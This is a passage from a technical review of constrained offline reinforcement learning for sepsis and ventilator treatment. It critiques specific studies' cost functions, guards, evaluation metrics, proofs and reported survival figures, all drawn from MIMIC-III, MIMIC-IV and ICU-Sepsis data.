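Guidelines offer thresholds that rest on published evidence and that doctors can check. For vasopressors, Fang and colleagues cite clinical studies in which typical doses are 0.1–0.2 µg/kg/min, doses above 0.5 are considered high, and doses above 0.75 are associated with higher mortality. One study linked doses above 1 to 90% mortality. But doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so much of that mortality may come from the illness. A strict cap could take away the only treatment keeping some of them alive. In Fang and colleagues' sepsis data, doctors exceeded 0.75 in 2.27% of decisions. A threshold also doesn't determine the cost limit. For example, the guideline's blood pressure target of 65 mm Hg doesn't specify how many hours a policy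 may let a patient spend below it.

Doctors can use clinical judgement to fill those gaps and to include harms for which no guideline has a number. They can also adjust the costs for a particular patient, who may fear disability more than death. But the numbers are hard to defend. Nambiar and colleagues' costs, for example, make two episodes of dangerously low blood sugar as bad as one death. Other doctors would choose different numbers and get a different policy. Fang and colleagues add that hand-set costs may not suit individual patients or carry over to other treatments.

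Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the cost from clinicians' behaviour. The program trains a policy under its current estimate of the cost, compares the policy's decisions with the clinicians', and raises the cost of decisions that clinicians avoided. It repeats these steps until the two sets of decisions are hard to tell apart. This can pick up unwritten precautions that clinicians follow, such as avoiding sudden dose changes in certain patients. Fang and colleagues' version, the Constraint Transformer, also uses the patient's history.

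However, it assumes that doctors avoided those decisions because they were harmful. Doctors may also rarely choose a treatment because it is new or because of their hospital's habits, and the data wouldn't distinguish these reasons from harm. Harmful treatments that doctors use routinely would get a low cost, so limiting the inferred cost wouldn't correct the high tidal volumes in the ventilation records. Someone still has to choose the limit on that cost.

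The choice between policies A and B, or between irregular heart rhythm and death, is a value judgement that more records can't settle. The multiplier makes part of that judgement explicit. In the example with three plans, $\lambda$ converged to 0.04 per hour, so allowing one more hour of irregular rhythm per patient would save 4 more patients in 100. The limit was preventing 25 hours of irregular rhythm for each additional death. Few doctors would accept that trade if they saw it stated, but without the multiplier, a limit of 1.2 hours looks cautious.

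## Sepsis: what constrained policies did on patient records

Researchers have tried both kinds of restriction on sepsis treatment, mostly with MIMIC-III, the database used to train the AI Clinician. Every result in this section comes from those records or from simulations built on them.

### Early limits on sudden changes and side effects

The AI Clinician's reward depended only on survival, so it did not penalize switching between no vasopressor and the highest dose every four hours. Such abrupt changes can make blood pressure swing dangerously. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) was an early paper on this problem.

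A year later, Satija and colleagues applied Multi-Objective SPIBB to fluid and vasopressor doses. Their method extends SPIBB to several outcomes and requires a high probability that the new policy does about as well as clinicians on each one. If clinicians' patients averaged 1.2 hours of irregular heart rhythm, a policy that raised survival would be allowed only if its patients averaged about 1.2 hours or less. Nobody has to choose that limit because it comes from current practice, but it also doesn't require the policy to cause less harm than clinicians already do.

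### Costs inferred from clinicians' doses

Fang and colleagues (preprint 2024, journal version 2025) developed the Constraint Transformer, which infers the cost from clinicians' decisions. They first counted extreme vasopressor doses in MIMIC-III. For comparison, they trained a policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that outputs exact doses and has no safeguard against choosing unfamiliar ones.

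| Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | Physicians | DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Dose above 0.75 | 2.27% | 7.44% |
| Dose above 0.9 | 1.71% | 7.40% |
| Change above 0.75 between steps | 2.45% | 21.00% |
| Change above 0.9 between steps | 1.88% | 20.62% |

Nearly all of DDPG's doses above 0.75 were also above 0.9, which suggests that the network tended to choose doses near the top of its range. Given the earlier sections, we would expect this from an algorithm that relies on its value estimates where it has little data.

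The 21% figure for sudden changes is harder to accept. A change of more than 0.75 requires a dose above 0.75 either before or after it, so each high dose can account for at most two such changes. If 7.44% of doses are that high, sudden changes can make up at most about 15% of steps, unless patients' records average fewer than four steps. The physicians' figures are consistent with this limit. DDPG clearly recommended more high doses than physicians gave, but the size of the difference in sudden changes is uncertain.

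The Constraint Transformer learns its cost and policy in four stages:

1. A sequence model learns from the records to predict the clinician's next dose, the patient's next state and the reward. Its inputs are the patient's recent history and a target for the total future reward.
2. The program gives this model a very high target and lets it generate trajectories of ten steps. Fang and colleagues treat these as violations, on the reasoning that a policy chasing an excessive reward will break safety rules.
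3. A second network learns to give a high cost to the generated trajectories and a low cost to the recorded ones. It uses the patient's history, and an attention layer sets how much each step contributes to the total.
4. A constrained algorithm learns a policy that maximises reward while keeping this cost under a limit.

A patient's history matters because doctors gave different vasopressor doses to patients whose current states looked the same. Two patients with a blood pressure of 65 mm Hg may need different doses if one's pressure is rising and the other's is falling.

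The second stage is the weakest because nobody observed the generated trajectories causing harm, and a high reward target can produce good as well as reckless treatment. The generator also makes prediction errors, so the second network may learn to recognise unrealistic laboratory values instead of dangerous doses.

Fang and colleagues found that patients with higher inferred costs died more often. Cost also rose with the SOFA score and with lactate, a blood measurement that rises when tissues lack oxygen. When they removed the attention layer, cost no longer rose with mortality. They attribute the relationship largely to poor medical decisions, but severe illness explains it just as well. If the cost mostly measures how sick patients are, it gives a policy little guidance on which dose to avoid.

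The learned cost function removed the extreme doses when Fang and colleagues combined it with a constrained decision transformer (CDT), a sequence model that chooses treatments to fit a reward target and a cost limit. The resulting policy never recommended a vasopressor dose above 0.11 µg/kg/min or changed the dose by more than 0.10. With a cost function the team wrote by hand, the same algorithm recommended no vasopressor at all.

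They call the hand-written version overly conservative and the 0.11 version more appropriate. But in the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III data, half of the vasopressor doses that clinicians gave were above 0.22, twice this policy's maximum, and a quarter were above 0.45. A patient whose blood pressure stays low at 0.11 needs a higher dose or another treatment, and the policy can't recommend the higher dose.

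### A score that rewards low doses

Fang and colleagues judged their policies by the survival of patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. They drew $N$ patients who had survived and $N$ who had died, then ranked all of them by the difference between the doctor's dose and the policy's. The score is

$$\omega = \frac{\text{survivors among the } N \text{ patients with the smallest differences}}{N}$$

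A policy whose doses had no relation to survival would score about 50%. Fang and colleagues interpret a higher score as a sign that the policy is closer to optimal.

But survivors are usually less ill, so they need less vasopressor. Suppose 80 of 100 survivors and 50 of 100 patients who died received no vasopressor, while everyone else received 0.4 µg/kg/min. A policy that never gives the drug exactly matches 130 patients, 80 of whom survived. If chance decides which 100 of them rank first, the policy scores about 62%. A policy that gives everyone 0.4 µg/kg/min scores about 38%. Neither score depends on whether the drug works, so the policy that withheld it would still score higher even if the drug saved a third of the patients in shock.

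The published results show the same pattern. The CDT policy with the hand-written cost, which gave no vasopressor, scored 59.9% on vasopressor doses. DDPG, which often gave too much, scored 51.5%. The policy with the inferred cost scored 65.2%, but withholding the drug from everyone was enough to achieve more than half of that improvement over DDPG.

Fang and colleagues' headline figure, an improvement of 8.85 percentage points over DDPG, uses fluid and vasopressor doses together. They tested four learning algorithms with four sources of cost:

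| Algorithm | No cost | Written by hand | Written by a language model | Inferred from clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOCE | 51.0% | 49.4% | 50.7% | 56.2% |
| COptiDICE | 51.3% | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| BCQ with a Lagrangian limit | 49.4% | 53.7% | 57.9% | 54.5% |
| CDT | 58.9% | 57.8% | 56.4% | 60.0% |

DDPG scored 51.2%. CDT gained 7.75 points without any cost and 8.85 with the inferred cost. The 1.1-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation across ten random seeds, which was 1.3 without the cost and 1.5 with it. Only VOCE gained clearly more from the inferred cost than from the other costs. BCQ did better with the language model's cost than with the inferred cost.

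Two standard estimates of the policy's value also disagree. CDT with the inferred cost had the best value of ten policies by weighted importance sampling (−3.51, against −3.79 for an ordinary Q-learning network). But it had the worst value by a doubly robust estimate, which adds a model of outcomes to the reweighting (−3.08, against −0.14). Giving no drugs scored better on that estimate, at −1.55.

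The comparison with clinicians' doses has an error somewhere. Giving no vasopressor differed from clinicians' doses by a root mean square of 0.32, so a policy whose dose never exceeds 0.11 can differ by at most 0.43. Fang and colleagues report 1.13 for their policy, more than the 0.89 for always giving the maximum dose. Caution can't produce a difference that large, though they give it as the explanation. The 0.11 maximum and the 1.13 difference can't describe the same policy on the same scale of doses.

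### A guard on states as well as treatments

Yan and colleagues' framework, Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (OGSRL), restricts which conditions a policy leads patients into, as well as which doses it gives. They presented it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. Its central part is the guard, a classifier that checks whether the records contain enough examples of a given combination of patient state and treatment. According to their conference slides, the idea of keeping a whole trajectory inside a region comes from control engineering.

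They used 18,923 intensive care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III, in steps of four hours. The policy chooses an exact fluid volume and an exact maximum vasopressor dose instead of one of 25 combinations. Training works as follows:

1. The program estimates how densely the records cover each combination of state and treatment. It then searches for a density cut-off that leaves a chosen share of the recorded combinations outside.
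2. It builds a model of patients by the nearest-neighbour method. To predict what happens after a treatment, the model finds recorded patients in similar states who received similar treatment and uses what happened to them next.
3. Each simulated step outside the guard's region carries a cost. Two clinical costs apply when oxygen saturation falls below 92% or urine output falls below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour.
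4. An algorithm called constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries treatments on simulated patients. It looks for the policy with the highest reward that keeps the guard cost and both clinical costs under their limits.

In the earlier example of fluid overload, a cut-off for rare treatments would have allowed each litre. OGSRL's guard can respond to the total because the state includes cumulative fluid input. It can flag a patient who has received nine litres as unfamiliar, and the policy incurs a cost for bringing the patient to that state.

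The limits on oxygen saturation and urine output are meant to prevent harm that even familiar treatment can cause. Oxygen saturation below 92% can mean that the tissues lack oxygen, and low urine output is an early sign of kidney injury. Yan and colleagues chose these two measures because they concern different vulnerable organs and intensive care units can monitor both continuously.

The state has 13 features. Ten change during the stay: ventilation, level of consciousness, three measures of oxygen supply, bilirubin, oxygen saturation, recent and cumulative urine output, and cumulative fluid. The other three are age, sex and whether the patient had been readmitted. Of the measurements that change, Yan and colleagues kept those whose correlation with the SOFA score was above 0.2, at the same step or up to three steps apart.

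This selection left out blood pressure, heart rate and lactate. Doctors adjust vasopressors mainly by blood pressure, but neither the policy nor the guard can distinguish a patient at 50 mm Hg from one at 80 if their other features match. If many patients with those 13 values had normal blood pressure and received no vasopressor, the guard will classify withholding the drug as familiar, even for a patient in shock.

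The reward also gives far more weight to completing the recovery of patients who are nearly well than to helping the sickest. It equals one divided by the SOFA score, so an improvement from 2 to 1 raises it by 0.5, while an improvement from 12 to 11 raises it by 0.008.

*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2026) applies a related guard to patients coming off machines that support the heart and also evaluates its policy with a learned patient model.

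### What OGSRL's guarantees assume

Yan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the guard accepts only supported combinations, and a policy that meets the guard's limit keeps to those combinations for a set number of steps. They also bound the error in the patient model's estimates. If the designer tightens the clinical limits by at least that error, the policy meets the original limits in reality and earns nearly the best reward possible within the supported combinations.

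The proofs need several assumptions:

- The density of the records changes smoothly between neighbouring states and treatments, and never falls below a fixed minimum inside the supported region. Yan and colleagues call this minimum a strong assumption in general but a reasonable one here.
- The guard's boundary is flexible enough to follow the region's shape.
- The recorded combinations are independent samples, although successive steps from one patient are closely related.
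- The state contains everything that affects both the choice of treatment and what happens next. Missing blood pressure is an obvious violation.

The guard in the experiments also differs from the one in the proofs. The proofs describe the supported region with a polynomial, but fitting one to more than fifty thousand combinations takes too much computation. The experiments therefore used a kernel density estimate, which measures how many recorded combinations lie nearby.

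The formula for how many records the guard needs contains a mistake. Let $N$ be the number of recorded combinations, $\alpha_c$ the share that the guard may leave outside, and $\alpha$ a smaller share that the proof uses for the whole population. The proof shows that the probability of the guard accepting unsupported combinations is at most

$$e^{-2N(\alpha_c - \alpha)^2}$$

The theorem itself has $e^{-2N^2(\alpha_c - \alpha)}$, and the paper uses it to calculate the required number of records. With a gap of 0.01 between the two shares and a 5% chance of failure, this incorrect formula gives 13 records, while the correct one gives about 15,000. MIMIC-III has more than 15,000 combinations, but they come from about 11,400 patients in the training set.

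The bound on the estimation error has another problem. One part covers what may happen after the policy has gone beyond $H$ guaranteed steps. If $m$ is the largest possible reward or cost in one step, that part equals

$$\varepsilon_H = \frac{\gamma^{H+1}(2-\gamma)\,m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20 steps per trajectory, this is about 8,180 times $m$. The largest total any policy could reach is 100 times $m$, so the bound is too loose to be useful. A discount factor of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.28 times $m$, but the guard's limit needs a factor close to 1 to control the chance of leaving the supported region. The theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible with enough data and a long enough horizon, but it doesn't certify the policy that Yan and colleagues trained.

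### What the guard changed

Yan and colleagues tested each algorithm with and without the guard. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) is similar to CPO but has no clinical limits. In the table, a dose agrees with the clinician's if the two differ by less than a set threshold. The next column shows how often the policy increased treatment at steps with low oxygen or low urine output.

| Algorithm | Guard | Agreement with clinicians | Treatment increased when needed | Estimated mortality |
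|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | No | 0.789 | 13.0% | 4.86% |
| CQL | Yes | 0.909 | 30.5% | 5.53% |
| TRPO | No | 0.00004 | 2.5% | No estimate |
| TRPO | Yes | 0.571 | 36.9% | 2.32% |
| CPO | No | 0.00004 | 49.6% | No estimate |
| CPO (full OGSRL) | Yes | 0.549 | 44.8% | 1.38% |
| Standard care | – | – | – | 6.32% |

The guard had its largest effect on the policies trained with simulated patients. Their doses agreed with clinicians' more than half the time with the guard and almost never without it. Without the guard, the simulated trajectories also became so unstable that Yan and colleagues couldn't estimate mortality. A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions even when the nearest patients are very different, so a policy can exploit the model's errors by choosing doses that nobody received. OGSRL changed fluid doses between steps by an average of 647 mL, compared with 648 mL for clinicians.

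The clinical limits had a smaller effect. Compared with standard care, guarded TRPO reduced the number of low-urine states by 19.0%, and OGSRL, which limits those states, reduced it by 19.6%. The limits mattered more without the guard. TRPO, which has no clinical limits, nearly doubled the number of low-oxygen states, while CPO, which has them, reduced it. OGSRL cut low-oxygen states by 49.8%, but guarded CQL, with no clinical limits, cut them by 59.4%.

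For CQL, which doesn't train on simulated patients, the guard brought the policy's choices closer to those of clinicians but raised estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%. This fits the general trade-off between staying close to clinicians and improving on them, although the difference in mortality is about as large as the variation between runs.

More treatment isn't always the right response to low oxygen, either. The policy controls only fluid and vasopressor, and a patient whose oxygen is low because of fluid in the lungs may need less fluid. The measure counts an increase as appropriate regardless of what caused the low oxygen.

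### Where the 1.38% mortality comes from

Yan and colleagues report a 78% reduction in estimated mortality and a 51% increase in reward. According to the appendix, they estimated mortality by simulating treatment for patients from the test set. The policy chooses each treatment and the nearest-neighbour model predicts the next state, until the patient enters a "dead" state or the simulation reaches its maximum length. Estimated mortality is the share of simulated patients who die.

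The 6.32% figure for standard care is far below what other studies of the same database imply. In ICU-Sepsis, the simulator that Choudhary and colleagues built from MIMIC-III, 22% of patients die within 90 days under the clinicians' estimated policy. The gap exists partly because OGSRL's trajectories cover only about three days around the onset of sepsis and so miss patients who die later. Yan and colleagues don't report how many patients in their cohort died, so readers can't check whether the model reproduces even the early deaths.

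They also report a standard deviation for every estimate for a learned policy but none for standard care, so they may have counted recorded deaths for clinicians and simulated deaths for the policies. If the model predicts too few deaths because it averages over neighbours who mostly survived, every simulated policy will appear to do better than clinicians. A fair comparison would run the clinicians' estimated policy through the same model.

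The policy was also trained on the same kind of model later used to evaluate it. CPO learns to steer patients into states where the nearest-neighbour method wrongly predicts recovery, and the evaluation then counts those patients as survivors. Yan and colleagues built the evaluation model from the complete dataset, including the test patients, so it isn't an independent check.

ICU-Sepsis gives a rough idea of how large an improvement to expect. Its best possible policy, calculated with full knowledge of the simulator, raises survival from 78% to 88%, a 45% reduction in mortality. OGSRL's estimated reduction is 78%, even though its policy had to learn from records and satisfy three restrictions. The two models differ in states, doses and follow-up, so the comparison doesn't disprove OGSRL's estimate, but it is a reason to suspect the patient model before attributing the reduction to the policy.

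Yan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The policy ignores antibiotics, ventilation and nutrition, its four-hour steps miss rapid changes, and all the patients came from one hospital system. Doctors may find it hard to trust the guard because its boundary comes from statistical density, not a medical reason they could check.

### Limits in training followed by a filter

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) measures how much safety comes from training and how much from a filter applied afterwards. The training method combines constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ) with implicit Q-learning (IQL) and a Lagrangian penalty. The filter then changes any recommended treatment that breaks a clinical guideline. Zhang and Mi wrote four rules based on the 2021 edition of the sepsis guideline and tested everything in ICU-Sepsis.

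Training alone left a violation rate of 22.88%, the lowest of the methods compared. The filter reduced it to 0.41% and changed about 21% of the policy's decisions. (The reported reduction is 97.2%, but these figures give 98.2%.) So even a policy trained with the rules needed the filter to prevent most of its violations.

A filter that overrides one decision in five is part of the treatment policy. Blocking a treatment can spoil a plan that depended on it, as the previous section explained, and here that could happen several times during one patient's stay.

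The trained policy's survival rate was 78.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Random choices do about as well in ICU-Sepsis, so the policy showed no measurable survival benefit, although Zhang and Mi call its result competitive.

ICU-Sepsis can also hide the dangers of unusual treatments. If a policy chooses a treatment that appears too rarely in the records for the patient's current state, the simulator chooses the next state as if the policy had picked one of the common treatments at random. This lets researchers run algorithms that need every option in every state, but it gives a dangerous, untried dose the same effect as average care. Filters and training limits may therefore reduce violations in ICU-Sepsis without showing whether the replacement treatments would help or harm real patients.

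### Stays of different lengths

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Tu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses how patient records represent a stay. Most clinical models use short, fixed-length time series, but patients may leave intensive care after a day or stay for weeks. A three-day window cuts off the later treatment of long-stay patients and may separate a decision from the death or recovery that followed it.

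Longer trajectories keep that outcome but make learning harder. With a decision every four hours and a reward only at the end, a ten-day stay provides one reward for 60 decisions. Tu and colleagues added intermediate rewards and report better performance and more robust safety on MIMIC-III. The AI Clinician team had avoided such rewards because they may favour short-term improvements over survival.

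### Which results can be compared

Comparisons within a study are the most informative because the patients, states and scoring stay the same. They give fairly good evidence that OGSRL's guard keeps a policy trained on simulated patients near recorded care, and that a filter removes most violations of rules it can check directly. The evidence that an inferred cost improves treatment is weaker, because policies that give low doses score higher and CDT gained little from the cost.

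Two studies trained CQL on 18,923 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III but measured agreement with clinicians differently. Nambiar and colleagues counted agreement only when the policy chose the same one of 25 dose combinations as the clinician, and found 30% agreement. Yan and colleagues accepted any dose within a set distance of the clinician's, and found 79%. OGSRL's agreement of 0.549 is therefore no evidence that it stays closer to clinicians than Nambiar and colleagues' CQL policy did.

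The survival figures differ even more:

| Study | What the figure measures | Learned policy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Survivors among patients with the closest vasopressor doses | 65.2% | 50% expected by chance |
| Yan and colleagues | Simulated deaths over about three days | 1.38% | 6.32% under standard care |
| Zhang and Mi | Simulated survival to 90 days | 78.4% | 78% for random choices |

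OGSRL's 1.38% isn't comparable with the 78.4% survival in ICU-Sepsis, even after subtracting it from 100%. Violation rates based on different rules aren't comparable either. For example, a policy that never exceeds a dose of 0.75 µg/kg/min may still break a guideline rule at every step by giving a patient in shock too little.

Most of these studies do use the same four-hour time step, which *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) identifies as the established convention. The paper compares it with steps of one, two and eight hours because of concerns that such coarse steps distort how patients change. Using the same step makes the studies easier to compare, but it may also give them the same distortion. Their patients overlap too, so similar results from several MIMIC-III studies aren't independent confirmation.

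The policies sometimes recommend different treatments. The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, while Fang and colleagues' policy never recommended more than half the typical recorded dose. Both teams supported their policies by noting that patients survived more often when the doses they received were close to those the policy recommended. The two recommendations are incompatible for patients in severe shock, and this survival comparison can't determine which is better.

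## Ventilator settings: what constrained policies did on patient records

Ventilation policies are easier to test than sepsis policies because trials support specific limits, such as a tidal volume of 6 mL/kg, and engineers can simulate how the lungs respond to a setting that nobody has tried on a patient. The treatment decision is more complicated, though, since clinicians adjust several settings together.

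### Counting the combinations

A clinician first chooses the ventilator's mode, which determines how it delivers each breath. Volume control delivers a set tidal volume, and pressure control applies a set pressure. The clinician also sets PEEP, FiO2, breaths per minute and the ratio of inhalation to exhalation time. The mode is categorical, while most of the other settings are continuous.

Ordinary Q-learning networks need a list of separate treatments, so researchers divide each continuous setting into levels. With seven levels each, three settings give $7^3 = 343$ combinations and six give $7^6 = 117{,}649$. The largest dataset in this section covers about 1.25 million hours of ventilation. Spread evenly across the six-setting combinations, that is fewer than 11 hours each, and those hours would still be divided among patients in different states. Three levels per setting would reduce the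 total to 729, but a single level might then include tidal volumes of both 6 and 9 mL/kg, which pose very different risks to the lungs.

### VentAI and DeepVent

VentAI, which Peine and colleagues published in 2021, followed the AI Clinician's design, including its four-hour steps and its rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death. The team took 11,943 periods of volume-controlled ventilation from MIMIC-III and sorted the steps from the first 72 hours into 650 groups of similar patient states. The actions were the 343 combinations of tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2. VentAI used ordinary Q-learning, so it is a baseline for the restricted methods that followed.

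The policy from Peine and colleagues had an estimated return of 83.3, against 51.1 for clinicians. The clinicians' figure looks too low. In the MIMIC-III cohort, 15.8% of patients died within 90 days, which gives an average return of 84.2 − 15.8 = 68.4 before discounting. When Peine and colleagues also compared their best policy with clinicians' observed behaviour, its lead on the test patients fell from 40.9 points to 20.9.

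The published changes in tidal volume show where the policy departed from practice:

| Tidal volume (mL/kg) | Clinicians' share of decisions | VentAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5–5 | 0.1% | 6.8% |
| 5–7.5 | 17.0% | 51.5% |
| 7.5–10 | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| Above 10 | 19.0% | 8.8% |

Most of the shift was towards the volumes that guidelines recommend. But VentAI also chose 2.5–5 mL/kg at 2,453 of the 36,225 test decisions, while clinicians chose it at only 47. Data were scarce in general, with only about 109,000 training decisions for 222,950 possible pairs of patient group and action (650 groups × 343 actions).

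VentAI also changed settings more often than clinicians. In two example patients, it made 23 and 25 changes over 72 hours, while clinicians made 16 and 5. Both patients had died, but their estimated returns under VentAI were +96 and +98, close to the value for certain survival. Peine and colleagues suggest that frequent adjustment may be a benefit, and cite an animal study in which varying the breaths affected lung function. The clustering could also cause many of the changes, because a patient who barely crosses the border between two groups may get quite different settings. The reward, like the AI Clinician's, did not penalize switching.

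*DeepVent*, introduced by Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, was the first prominent attempt to add a restriction. They kept the 343 actions and trained a neural network with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar treatments. They compared it with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which uses one network to choose the next treatment and another to value it. This reduces overestimation but does not specifically protect against treatments missing from the records.

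DeepVent chose tidal volumes mostly between 5 and 7.5 mL/kg and PEEP mostly at 5 cm H2O or below. The DDQN spread its PEEP choices up to 15 cm H2O and often chose tidal volumes above 15 mL/kg, which doctors rarely used. Its value estimates also exceeded 1, the highest return possible, and the excess was greater for patients with unusual measurements. DeepVent's average estimates stayed below 1. This is good evidence that CQL kept DeepVent from making extreme recommendations like the DDQN's.

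The evidence for better survival is weaker. DeepVent's estimated value was 0.743, compared with 0.502 for physicians, but a policy that only imitated the physicians scored 0.572. Part of DeepVent's gain may therefore come from comparing a fitted estimate with the physicians' recorded outcomes.

DeepVent's training also put little weight on survival early in treatment. Kondrup and colleagues rewarded survival at the end and improvement in APACHE II, a score of illness severity, at each step. With their discount factor of 0.75 and 18 four-hour steps, the final reward has a weight of $0.75^{17}$, or about 0.0075, at the first decision. The difference between certain survival and certain death is then worth 0.015, while an immediate improvement of a tenth of the APACHE range is worth 0.1. Training therefore rewarded early decisions mostly for improving measurements over the next few hours.

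### Limiting the size of each change

In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) limited how far a recommendation could differ from the patient's current settings. They used hourly records of 1,118 covid-19 admissions to Dutch intensive care units, and their policies controlled only PEEP and FiO2.

One constraint arranged PEEP and FiO2 levels on a grid and let a policy change either or both by only one level at a time. A patient with PEEP of 6–10 cm H2O and FiO2 of 40–60% could move to a neighbouring level, but not straight to the highest settings. The constraint also limited when a policy could recommend stopping ventilation.

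This rule prevents abrupt changes, such as those a policy like VentAI might make when a patient moves between groups, but it doesn't limit the total change over several hours. PEEP had four levels, so a policy could still go from the lowest to the highest in three hours. The rule can also delay urgent treatment. If a patient on 30% oxygen suddenly deteriorates, the policy can recommend 40–60% but must wait another hour before going higher. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can exclude a larger change that would be better, and that doctors may then choose better than the policy.

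The team trained 69,120 networks and evaluated each with and without the restriction, giving 138,240 policies. They then tested whether policies that scored well still did so when the reward struck a different balance between short-term gas exchange and final outcomes. Of 17,182 policies with good initial scores, 44% did poorly.

That check can expose a policy that does well under only one definition of success, but it can't rule out lucky results, because every policy was tested on the same 30% of admissions, or about 335 patients. With 138,240 policies, some would look good on those patients by chance, and could still do so under several versions of the reward. One policy that passed both rounds had a systematic bias against PEEP of 10–14 with FiO2 of 80–100%, which the researchers found only by inspecting its Q-values.

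### Rejecting settings that clinicians would be unlikely to choose

ConformalDQN restricts the policy with a threshold calibrated on held-out patients. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi developed it in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (2024), using 29,270 patients from MIMIC-IV and the same 343 actions. They adopted DeepVent's reward but reversed the sign of the APACHE term. In the formula Kondrup and colleagues printed, a worsening score would earn a positive reward.

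The restriction works in four steps:

1. A network estimates the probability $\hat{\pi}_b(s,a)$ that clinicians would choose each action in each state.
2. For each of $n$ held-out decisions, the program calculates $1 - \hat{\pi}_b(s,a)$ for the action the clinician took. The score is high when the choice was unexpected.
3. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For an accepted miss rate $m$, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-m) \rceil$.
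4. In use, the policy considers only actions with scores at or below the threshold, and picks the one with the highest Q-value.

For example, with 99 held-out decisions and a 10% miss rate, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.96, the policy may use any action with an estimated probability of at least 0.04.

This is in effect the threshold rule of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), with a principled way to set the threshold. If new decisions resemble the held-out ones, the permitted actions will include the clinician's choice at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, although a less accurate network will need a looser threshold.

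The guarantee covers only how often the permitted actions include the clinician's choice, so the policy can still choose a setting that is common but harmful. Requiring a lower miss rate also loosens the restriction. At a miss rate of 1%, the threshold in the example becomes the highest of the 99 scores, so a single very unusual decision could let the policy choose many rare settings. The 90% is an average over all decisions, so the permitted actions could include the clinician's choice almost always for routine patients but much less often for rare ones, for whom the protection matters most.

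Eghbali and colleagues report higher estimated 90-day survival with their method than with the methods they compared it to. They would need to recalibrate the threshold for a hospital with different practices before the coverage guarantee applied there.

### Six settings without coarse levels

IntelliLung is a European project to build a decision support system for ventilation. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) combined MIMIC-IV, eICU and the European database HiRID into a dataset of 12,572 patients and 1,252,505 hours. Their policies control six settings: mode, breathing rate, tidal volume (in volume control), driving pressure (in pressure control), PEEP and FiO2. Driving pressure is the pressure added above PEEP to inflate the lungs.

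The first approach divided ventilator settings into separate levels defined by clinicians. This gave 26,880 combinations, of which only 1,870 (7%) appeared in the records. The rest were removed to make the approach workable, so a policy can't choose them however much it overestimates their value. But the list of allowed combinations is the same for every patient. Settings that clinicians used only for one unusual group therefore remain available for everyone, and only CQL's penalty discourages their use for other patients.

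They also split the Q-value into a sum with one part for each setting. With six settings at seven levels, the network would then estimate 42 numbers instead of 117,649, and every use of a PEEP level would help to estimate its value. The weakness is that a sum can't represent how settings interact. Suppose four equally common combinations have these survival rates:

| PEEP | FiO2 | Actual survival | Best estimate from a sum |
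|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 50% | 60% |
| Low | High | 80% | 70% |
| High | Low | 80% | 70% |
| High | High | 70% | 80% |

Raising either setting alone helps, but raising both helps less than raising one. The sum doesn't account for this, so a policy that maximizes it selects high levels of both, and survival is 70% instead of the achievable 80%.

The alternative is a hybrid policy, which chooses the mode as a category and the other settings as exact numbers. Yousuf and colleagues adapted implicit Q-learning (IQL), which copies better recorded decisions more often. To copy a decision, the program needs to know how likely the policy is to make it. For a hybrid decision, it adds the log-probability of the recorded mode, $a^d$, to that of the recorded continuous settings, $a^c$:

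$$\log \pi(s,a) = \log \pi_d(s,a^d) + \log \pi_c(s,a^c)$$

They also adapted EDAC, an algorithm that trains several Q-networks and lowers the value of treatments on which the networks disagree.

| Policy | Estimated return | Similarity to recorded decisions (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | – |
| Hybrid IQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL with separate levels | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| Hybrid EDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

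The estimated return rises as the policy moves away from the records. This could mean that policies that depart further are better, or that the estimates are too high where data are sparse. Yousuf and colleagues think clinicians are most likely to accept hybrid IQL, even though it has the smallest estimated improvement.

To test the effect of coarse levels, the researchers converted the hybrid IQL policy's exact settings to levels and then back to numbers. Similarity fell from −0.38 to −36 when they replaced each level with its most common recorded value, to −619 with its average value, and to −2,453 with a random value from within it. With the average and random values, the estimated returns became greatly inflated or grew without limit.

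The scale exaggerates the clinical difference. Clinicians often set round numbers, so a PEEP of 5.7 may be very improbable in the records but affect a patient almost the same way as 6. The experiment still shows that a network may give unreliable values for settings only slightly different from those it learned from. It also shows that a policy tested on levels is incomplete until someone specifies how to convert each level into a setting.

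The reward is higher when ventilation is shorter and when seven measurements, including blood pH, oxygen and heart rate, stay within chosen ranges. Earlier rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death far outweighed a range score that could reach only 1 per step. Yousuf and colleagues used ventilator-free days instead, and the resulting Q-values correlated more strongly with the range score (0.37, compared with 0.04 when they combined the ranges with survival).

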